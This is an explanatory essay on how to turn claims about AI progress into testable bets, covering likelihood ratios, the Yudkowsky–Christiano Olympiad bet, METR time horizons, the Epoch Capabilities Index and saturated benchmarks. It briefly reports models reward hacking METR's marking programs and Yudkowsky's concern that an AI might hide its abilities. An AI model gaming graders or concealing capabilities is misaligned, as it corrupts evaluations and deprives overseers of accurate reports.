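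Sceptics' claim that progress will "eventually" slow is equally weak, because it is compatible with any year's progress, fast or slow. Adding a date is not enough if the rest of the claim is vague. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by then people will have "broadly acknowledged" that LLMs are reaching a plateau, but does not say how many people, or which ones. *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, lists Marcus's forecasts for users to bet on. Its creator plans to settle them by general consensus "of some sort", and declines to bet because that is so poorly defined.

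So the charge holds against anyone who is nearly certain of extinction because of a theory with no implications for present systems. It doesn't show that AI is safe. It also concerns the goals AI systems will have rather than the speed of progress, about which both sides can make risky predictions for next year.

### How much a result should count

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The rule for using it is

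odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Odds of 1 to 1 mean 50%, and odds of 2 to 1 mean about 67%. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the observation is impressive.

Suppose someone gives equal odds to "progress continues" and "progress slows after 2030". They give a probability of 0.60 that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by about 14 points next year if progress continues, and 0.55 if it slows after 2030, since a slowdown in the 2030s would hardly affect next year. If the score then rises by that much, the ratio is 0.60/0.55, or 1.09, which moves "progress continues" from 50% to about 52%.

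A rise of under 5 points has a probability of 0.05 if progress continues and 0.30 if it slows by 2028, a ratio of one sixth. If "continues" and "slows by 2028" again start at equal odds, seeing such a rise lowers the probability of "continues" from 50% to about 14%.

| Result next year | Probability if progress continues | Probability under the rival | Ratio | "Continues" moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
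| Rise of about 14 points | 0.60 | 0.55 (slows after 2030) | 1.09 | 52% |
| Rise under 5 points | 0.05 | 0.30 (slows by 2028) | 0.17 | 14% |
| Rise of 5 points or more | 0.95 | 0.70 (slows by 2028) | 1.36 | 58% |

The last row follows from the one above it, because the score must rise either by less than 5 points or by at least 5. A rise of less than 5 points would count against "continues" far more strongly than a larger rise would count for it. This is fair because larger rises are common under both hypotheses, while smaller ones are rare under "continues".

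Evidence from good years accumulates slowly. Four rises in a row of about 14 points, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.09, would raise the probability of "continues" from 50% to only about 59% against a slowdown after 2030. Even 59% is generous, because the calculation assumes the four years are independent evidence, and the same investment boom might explain them all.

Estimating how probable a result is under each hypothesis is hard, though the arithmetic that follows is easy. Two people who disagree about those probabilities can see the same result and change their beliefs in opposite directions. They should therefore write their probabilities down before the result comes in, when neither knows which ones will favor their own view.

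### Rewriting a vague claim

To make a claim testable, its author has to choose a quantity, say who will measure it, set a threshold and fix a date. They also need *resolution criteria*, which are rules agreed in advance for deciding whether the claim came true, including what to do if the measurement fails. They should also say which result would count against them, because this helps them find out whether they meant what they said. People often skip this step because it seems to follow from the threshold.

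The table applies these steps to two popular claims. The thresholds are illustrations, and a real claimant might reasonably choose others.

| Step | "AI is hitting a wall" | "Progress is exponential" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Rise in the best ECI score during 2027 | Growth in the longest 50% time horizon during 2027, and again during 2028 |
| Source | Epoch AI's published scores | METR's published estimates |
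| Threshold | Under 5 points | Between 3.3-fold and 8-fold in each year |
| Date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
| Resolution criteria | Count only models the public can use; take both scores from one edition of the index; call it off if leading developers pause training | Use one set of tasks throughout; call it off if METR considers the tasks too easy to measure the best models |
| Counts against it | A rise of 5 points or more | Growth outside the range in either year |

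A wall ought to mean that progress has almost stopped, so a rise of 7 points would refute the first claim even if it were half the usual rise. Someone who only meant that progress would slow needs a higher threshold and should state it before the year begins. Someone who thinks benchmarks don't measure what matters, as Thane Ruthenis does, should name something else to measure, such as how many month-long projects an AI system can finish without help. If they reject every proposed measure, nobody can check their claim.

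Counting only public models could understate AI progress. OpenAI has already held back a model over safety concerns, and if other companies did the same, the best public score might stall while progress inside the companies continued. If unreleased models also counted, outsiders would have to take the companies' word for the scores. Either rule can work if both sides accept it before they know whom it will favour.

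The second claim requires a quantity with a true zero, so it can use time horizons but not the ECI. The range in the table comes from METR's doubling times of seven months over the long run and four months for 2024–25. Over 12 months, these give growth of about 3.3-fold (2^(12/7)) and 8-fold (2^(12/4)).

The claim also needs to cover two years, because one year gives only a single growth factor, which fits an exponential, a sigmoid or a superexponential curve. If the horizon grew fivefold in 2027 and twofold in 2028, the claim would fail because growth had slowed. If it grew fivefold and then twentyfold, the claim would fail because growth had sped up, as people who expect an intelligence explosion predict.

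### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, both take the risk of catastrophe seriously but disagree about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. In late 2021 they spent hours trying to turn that disagreement into a bet, and found it surprisingly difficult.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the dispute. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff because before anyone builds an astonishing machine, somebody will build a slightly less astonishing one that is already worth a lot of money. He makes this testable by predicting that world output, which was doubling about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one third.

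Yudkowsky thinks the important change may come all at once, as it did with the atomic bomb. He points out that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power plants. He also doubts that economic statistics would give much warning, because regulators might keep self-driving cars off the road until after AI had destroyed the world, and a clever AI system might hide its abilities until it was ready to use them.

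Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, but he and Yudkowsky both expected the next few years to look fairly normal. Yudkowsky predicted business as usual followed by a sudden end, while Christiano predicted steady growth that would become extraordinary only later. Either of them would probably have forecast the next year by extending the existing trend. Their predictions differed most for a period when it would be too late to settle a bet.

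Yudkowsky named some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as companies spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect that either before the world had faced the main danger. He was happy to bet on very fast economic growth, but doubted that Yudkowsky could win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for the best school-age mathematicians. They bet on whether an AI system built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his own probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. Christiano had started at 4%, but raised his estimate after looking at old problems and finding that solving four of the six was sometimes enough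 for gold.

Even this left room for argument. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, warned that a computer could solve many Olympiad problems by brute calculation. He thought a specialised program might have scored 35 points in 2015 without coming close to solving the hardest problem. Christiano had anticipated something like this and gave a separate forecast of 4% for the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually number 6, but not if number 6 was geometry.

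The deadline was ambiguous too. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. He explained the mix-up in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* and asked for the stricter reading. The two deadlines are only a few months apart, but AI is advancing fast enough that the difference could affect who wins the bet.

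In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's problems. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet or other tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The Manifold market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

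Yudkowsky had won, but it is less clear how much credit he should get. Christiano had agreed in advance to give him one *bit*, a likelihood ratio of 2, because Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano had put it at 8%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84% in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. Taken strictly, this means someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano withdrew that suggestion because neither of them had thought very hard about Olympiad problems, and said it would be reasonable to change one's mind very little.

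He said a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It provided little evidence about whether AI progress is continuous in areas where many companies compete, a question much closer to their disagreement. After the result, one commenter admitted losing track of which theories had produced the disagreement.

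The bet was still worth making, because both men had to give numbers in advance and the result counted against Christiano's, which was the more sceptical. But it was a small test of a large theory, and it doesn't settle how takeoff will go.

### Other wagers on AI progress

Gary Marcus has long challenged optimists to bet. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) responded to Musk's claims about how soon AGI would arrive. Two years later Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged that too in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million. Musk's prediction gave a date but no test for "smarter". A computer can beat any human at chess and still be unable to run a restaurant, so the two sides would have needed to agree on what the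 word meant.

Marcus did reach such an agreement with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Harder ones include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. The list has no physical tasks such as cooking.

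If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs to be more than 91% sure of winning for the bet to favour him. We can't infer Marcus's probability in the same way, and a note added to the terms warns readers against doing so.

A panel of judges will decide the result and can take months to do so. The judges may count a task as achieved even if no company has attempted it, provided it is feasible at modest cost, which the terms suggest might be $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The bettors later clarified the task of translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and made it easier. The system must succeed on all 20 papers, but the proofs should rely only on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics,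 or a short step away from them.

Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must do at least one of the book, screenplay and discovery tasks. If it did the other seven but none of those three, Marcus would win even though AI had made enormous progress, and his win would be poor evidence for a slowdown. A win for Brundage would be much more informative, and both men agree that it would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

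The wager is still open. Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, "or maybe any". That range is wide because so much depends on the judges, and Marcus has money on the result. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but those odds are far too old to be much use in judging his chances now.

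The Olympiad bet had a clear result but was only loosely connected to the dispute. The Marcus–Brundage wager is much closer to the question people care about, but it depends on what judges think of a screenplay. Bettors can partly avoid both problems by combining several events, each with its own number.

Before they accused others of making untestable claims, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the Mechanize founders, offered an even-odds bet that AI would pass no more than one of a list of milestones by the start of 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the milestones, which include scoring above 80% on every task in MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), scoring above 90% on a set of mathematics problems, a training run on hardware worth $1 billion, and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed.

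In a later comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the pair wrote that they would very probably lose. They deserve credit for taking the risk. Their list also shows how much the choice of milestones matters, since two high test scores would have been enough for them to lose the bet, even if no robot could handle dishes.

Financial figures are easier to check, but they can be a less direct measure of AI progress. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* uses the published revenue of three companies. One of its conditions is that Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in some quarter before the end of 2026. One bettor gives a crash roughly a 25% chance and the other about 4%, but both expect AI to develop more gradually than *AI 2027* describes. The bet therefore tests little of the disagreement between doomers and anti-doomers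 about the speed of AI progress. Fraud at a single company could also decide it.

### Why nobody can collect on a catastrophe

If a doomer wins a bet on human extinction, no one will be alive to pay or collect. Doomers therefore have no financial reason to accept an ordinary bet, however sure they are, so refusing one isn't evidence that they are bluffing.

The obvious fix is to pay the doomer first. Suppose an anti-doomer hands over $100 today, and the doomer promises to return $150 in ten years if humanity is still here. A doomer who puts extinction within the decade at 50% expects to repay $75 on average, and an anti-doomer who puts it at zero expects to receive $150, so both should be pleased with the bet. But it is also a loan at about 4% a year, which a person might accept just because they need money now. Agreeing to it is therefore little evidence of what either of them believes unless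 the repayment is much larger, and a larger repayment requires the anti-doomer to trust the doomer to save for a future the doomer doesn't expect.

Survival would be some evidence against a forecast of extinction, provided the forecast had a date. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a probability of 30%, another gives it zero, and a reader initially trusts them equally. If humanity survives until 2036, the reader should then give the second person about a 59% chance of being right. No reader could make the opposite update, because extinction would leave nobody alive to make it. Anti-doomers will therefore win every settled bet on extinction, whatever the real risk was, so a long record of such wins would prove much less than it seemed to.

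Christiano suggested a version of the bet on economic growth that would settle just before the end. Yudkowsky would win if the world economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, since that would leave no time for the gradual takeoff Christiano expects. Christiano found this unsatisfying because the conditions were somewhat arbitrary and Yudkowsky would still have to wait until almost the last moment to be paid.

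## Choosing what to measure

A bet on AI progress needs a number that both sides accept. The two usual candidates are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They rank models in broadly the same order, but a graph of time horizons curves sharply upward while a graph of the ECI rises steadily, because researchers calculate them differently.

### How METR computes a time horizon

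METR first measures how long its tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR uses only successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

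An AI model then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. For each model, METR fits a curve that links the human time for a task, t, to the model's probability of success, p. The curve is equivalent to

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b.

The left-hand side is the odds of success. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent b sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. A plot of p against the logarithm of t is a falling S-shaped curve called a logistic curve.

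Suppose h is one hour and b is 1, so that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The model then succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, about what Epoch AI reports for the best model in METR's original study. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, but that figure is unreliable because METR has too few tasks to measure rare failures. One of the paper's main authors estimates in a note for METR that measuring them would take about 300 varied tasks in every range of lengths.

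The success rate is an average over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks near that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the earlier steps do not use release dates, so METR did not build the exponential trend into its estimates.

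### How the ECI puts benchmarks on one scale

The ECI does without human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with many gaps because nobody runs every model on every test. They then assumed that each score depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope a:

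score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 3, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 95% and a model two units above it scores 99.8%, so the benchmark hardly separates them. The same two models would score 5% and 50% on a benchmark two units harder with the same slope. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. This puts two models on the same scale even if they have never taken the same benchmark, provided other models connect the benchmarks they did take.

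The scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI's public index uses the same method with larger numbers.

One number cannot describe everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If most of the hard benchmarks added to the index next year tested programming, it would favour models that program well.

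### One history in two shapes

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found a close match. The formula that links them, with h in minutes, is

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

They also found that the best models' capability had been rising by about 0.55 units a year. The table starts with GPT-4's score of 1.60 and adds 0.55 a year for three years. The table is an illustration, so its horizons differ a little from METR's.

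| Year | Capability | Rise | Time horizon | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 27.6 hours | 24 hours |

Each year, capability rises by the same amount and the horizon multiplies by 7.6. As long as the formula holds, a straight line on the ECI and a constant doubling time for the horizon are the same forecast. Someone who uses the ECI to argue that progress is "only linear" may therefore be describing the same models as someone who uses time horizons to argue that it is exponential.

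Some critics conclude that no single scale for plotting capability is correct. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%. The improvement from o3 to Opus 4.5 is nine percentage points when measured by score, but nearly a tripling when measured by time horizon. The commenter doubts that we would call a human engineer who passed 75% of the tasks three times as good as one who passed 65%. We can rank engineers by their exam results without knowing how many times better one is than another.

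The ECI has this problem too. Its even spacing depends on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-shaped curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

Taking hours literally also leads to the odd conclusion that a single model release advanced AI more than all previous research combined. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about twelve.

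The best reply is that people already measure work in hours. Employers pay by the hour, and zero hours means no work. A manager can understand "AI can do a month-long software project" but would need someone to explain what a score of 170 on the ECI means in practice. According to METR's note, the project's most important results were the long-run slope and the date when the trend would reach a month of work (167 hours), which the original paper put in 2030.

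A METR employee also responded to the suspicion that the logistic curve creates the exponential trend by trying a different curve, and still got exponential growth. The employee attributes this to METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly across doublings of length, and to models' raw scores on them rising at a fairly steady rate.

This is a good defence of using hours to describe which software tasks AI can do. It doesn't show that doubling the horizon doubles capability, or even that every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

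The choice of scale also affects METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This finding assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, and the confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

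### How far off a horizon can be

METR's 95% confidence intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and they have widened as models have improved. In January, METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises both estimates, but a difference of 10% or 20% still means very little.

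The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's January update enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those and used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that even this larger set was nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

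The original set also had few tasks of medium length. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 that take one to four hours, the range that contained the leading models' estimated horizons for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks but none of the six that took two to four hours, which lowered its estimated horizon to 59 minutes. Most of those six came from cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic may have avoided training on for safety reasons.

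The topics of all 14 tasks are public. A company could buy practice material on those topics and lengthen its model's time horizon by getting the model to solve one or two more tasks. It might do this without thinking about METR, because customers want AI that can program and train other models.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most participants could not expect to win. His best evidence is that on tasks from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired, so a "five-hour" task might take an engineer who knows the code an hour.

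If all the times were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be right. Witkin argues that the errors probably vary with the length of the task. Suppose the measured horizon goes from 2 hours to 16 in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If the 2-hour figure is right but a suitable expert could do the 16-hour tasks in 8 hours, the horizon doubled only twice, taking six months each time.

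*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty about the time humans take to complete tasks affects the results. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could change more if METR's best engineers had attempted the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether they had.

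The long-run trend holds even if the individual times contain large errors, so Witkin goes too far when he says we can learn "almost nothing" from the graph about whether AI will soon transform the world. His criticism is more convincing when applied to recent changes in the speed of progress. METR's author accepts a colleague's point that if METR has consistently misjudged the length of its longest tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

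### When the ruler changes

Adding and removing tasks can change estimated time horizons more than retiming them does. METR's January update lowered the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. The old figures imply 16-fold growth between the two models, and the new ones imply 59-fold. Mistakenly comparing the old GPT-4 figure with the new GPT-5 figure would give 25-fold. The update also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

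In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. This changes forecasts little, because if horizons double every four months, they grow enough to offset a 20% reduction in about six weeks.

Cheating is a much bigger problem. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the marking program instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if the figure doubles every four months. METR did not consider these figures robust.

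Horizons also depend on the kind of work. The METR note reports similar horizons in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for visual computer use, partly because models are poor at interpreting what is on a screen. If both horizons doubled every four months, computer use would trail software by about two years. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example from Tamay Besiroglu, who calculated that a horizon based on chess would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s.

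METR published updated measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its employees found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

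The longer tasks give METR more room to measure strong models. But their lengths are estimates, so doubts about the human times will remain.

### Saturated and faulty benchmarks

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch AI had declared the benchmark saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score can now rise by only 2.4 points, so a plot of scores through 2027 will flatten even if models keep improving.

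The problems also changed between those two scores. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, but the corrected edition in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43. The revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such corrections could easily explain a rise of five points, though not the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed, and The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything properly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a very high score could be a sign of memorisation.

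Combining benchmarks into the index does not remove these faults, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They also say the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them.

### A procedure for choosing a measure

It is best to start with the claim and find the measure closest to it. For a claim that AI is speeding up AI research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* is more relevant than a general benchmark. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Outsiders cannot repeat these measurements, so a forecaster has to weigh their relevance against the lack of independent checks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are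 Wrong* that tests a computer can mark favour tidy tasks over the messier ones people do at work, which is a reason to include at least one measure from real work.

Next comes *headroom*, the distance between today's best result and the highest result the test can measure. For a horizon, the time left is

months left = d × log₂(ceiling / current horizon),

where d is the doubling time in months. If the best model is at 12 hours, the test is reliable up to 16 and d is 4, the test will run out in less than two months. A two-year forecast would need a ceiling 64 times the current horizon, or 768 hours, which is about 19 working weeks. At the $100 an hour that METR has paid some of its participants, timing three people on just one task of that length would cost about $230,000.

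The forecaster should then find out whether AI companies train their models for the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have worked hardest and computers can check the answers. It did not find an acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark whose format recent training has not focused on, though it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. A forecast of general progress should include both a measure that companies train for heavily and one that they don't. If only the first rises, that is evidence of progress on that kind of task but much weaker evidence of progress elsewhere.

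The resolution criteria should specify how much compute a model may use on each attempt, and whether cheating counts as success, failure or no attempt. If the tasks change, somebody should test the old models on the new set. If a company has withdrawn those models, the comparison should include only models tested on the same tasks.

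## Telling a continuing trend from a slowing one

Once both sides have accepted a measure, they still have to agree on what a slowdown would look like. A sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential until fairly close to its inflection point, and METR's measurements are too rough to reveal small differences. People fitting curves to results from much the same AI models have variously found exponential growth, faster-than-exponential growth and growth that was already levelling off.

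### When the curves separate

A sigmoid with ceiling L, steepness k and inflection point t₀ is

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is tiny beside the term next to it, so the curve is nearly the same as the exponential

E(t) = L × e^(k(t − t₀)).

Dividing the sigmoid by the exponential gives

S(t) / E(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))).

If the early doubling time is d months, then e^(k(t − t₀)) equals 2^((t − t₀)/d). With a four-month doubling time, the ratio one year before the inflection is 1/(1 + 2^(−3)), or 8/9, so the sigmoid is 11% below the exponential. The ratio also equals the sigmoid's growth rate divided by the exponential's. The last column of the table gives the resulting doubling time, assuming the sigmoid keeps growing at its current rate.

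| Time | Sigmoid's shortfall | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months before inflection | 1.5% | 4.1 months |
| 12 months before | 11% | 4.5 months |
| 6 months before | 26% | 5.4 months |
| At inflection | 50% | 8 months |
| 6 months after | 74% | 15.3 months |
| 12 months after | 89% | 36 months |

METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so a single measurement can miss the slowdown even at the inflection point, when the sigmoid is at half the height of the exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that the warning comes so late because the slowdown is an extra term in the growth equation, for something like overcrowding, that starts out very small and eventually dominates.

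Measuring more models reduces the uncertainty. If four models had independent errors of that size, their average would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.4, and the shortfall would reach that factor five months before the inflection. But METR tests models on the same tasks, so their errors aren't independent.

This calculation also assumes that the original exponential was recorded and never refitted. An analyst who refits the curve after every release will absorb part of the slowdown into a longer doubling time. Over the last year before the inflection, the sigmoid in the table grows 4.5-fold, which corresponds to a doubling time of five and a half months. Few people would call that a slowdown, because *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) already gives the doubling time as four to seven months.

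The ceiling is even harder to estimate from early data. Doubling the ceiling L and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve unchanged. With a four-month doubling time, the same early data also fit an inflection two years later and a ceiling 64 times as high. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its horizons, partly because small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. It also says it has seen no sign of the growth slowing.

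Two exponentials can be hard to tell apart too. If one horizon doubles every four months and another every seven, their ratio after t months is

2^(t/4 − t/7) = 2^(3t/28).

This reaches two after a little over nine months. Someone who compares one new model with both forecasts after six months will usually learn very little.

### Why published doubling times differ

Much of the apparent disagreement about the present rate comes from measuring it from different starting dates. The table uses the figures METR published in January 2026 for its old and enlarged task sets, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

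| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth in a year at the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The 2019 figure for the new tasks mixes old and new scores, because METR had not run the oldest models on those tasks and used their old scores instead. Changing the start date from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the doubling time, a larger effect than changing the tasks. Extrapolating from a 12-hour horizon for one year gives about 43 hours with the longest doubling time in the right-hand set and 209 hours with the shortest.

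Averaging the figures wouldn't settle which one to use. The long series is less sensitive to any one model, but if progress sped up in 2024, it mixes two rates. The short series describes the recent rate better but depends heavily on a few releases. In January, a METR author wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper (METR, 2026). That corresponds to a doubling time of about three and a half months, but a comparison between two dates depends only on the models at each end.

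*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, also estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Its author's best guess was that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took a larger share of computing budgets. Growth would then be slower, but horizons would still more than triple every year.

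### A sigmoid that had already turned

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania, makes the most prominent case for a slowdown. The three researchers fitted a single sigmoid to METR's horizon estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint came out. On that curve, horizons measured in hours had already passed their period of fastest growth.

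They also offered an explanation. In their view, models improved at first because developers used more data and built larger networks, and then those gains levelled off. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, brought a second wave by adding trained reasoning. Their two-part model, slightly simplified, is

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where *base* and *reasoning* are sigmoids that depend on the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their scale. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The researchers multiply the two because reasoning is useful only in a model that already knows a good deal. They estimated that base ability had reached its inflection on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. Unless another breakthrough followed, the overall horizon would then level off.

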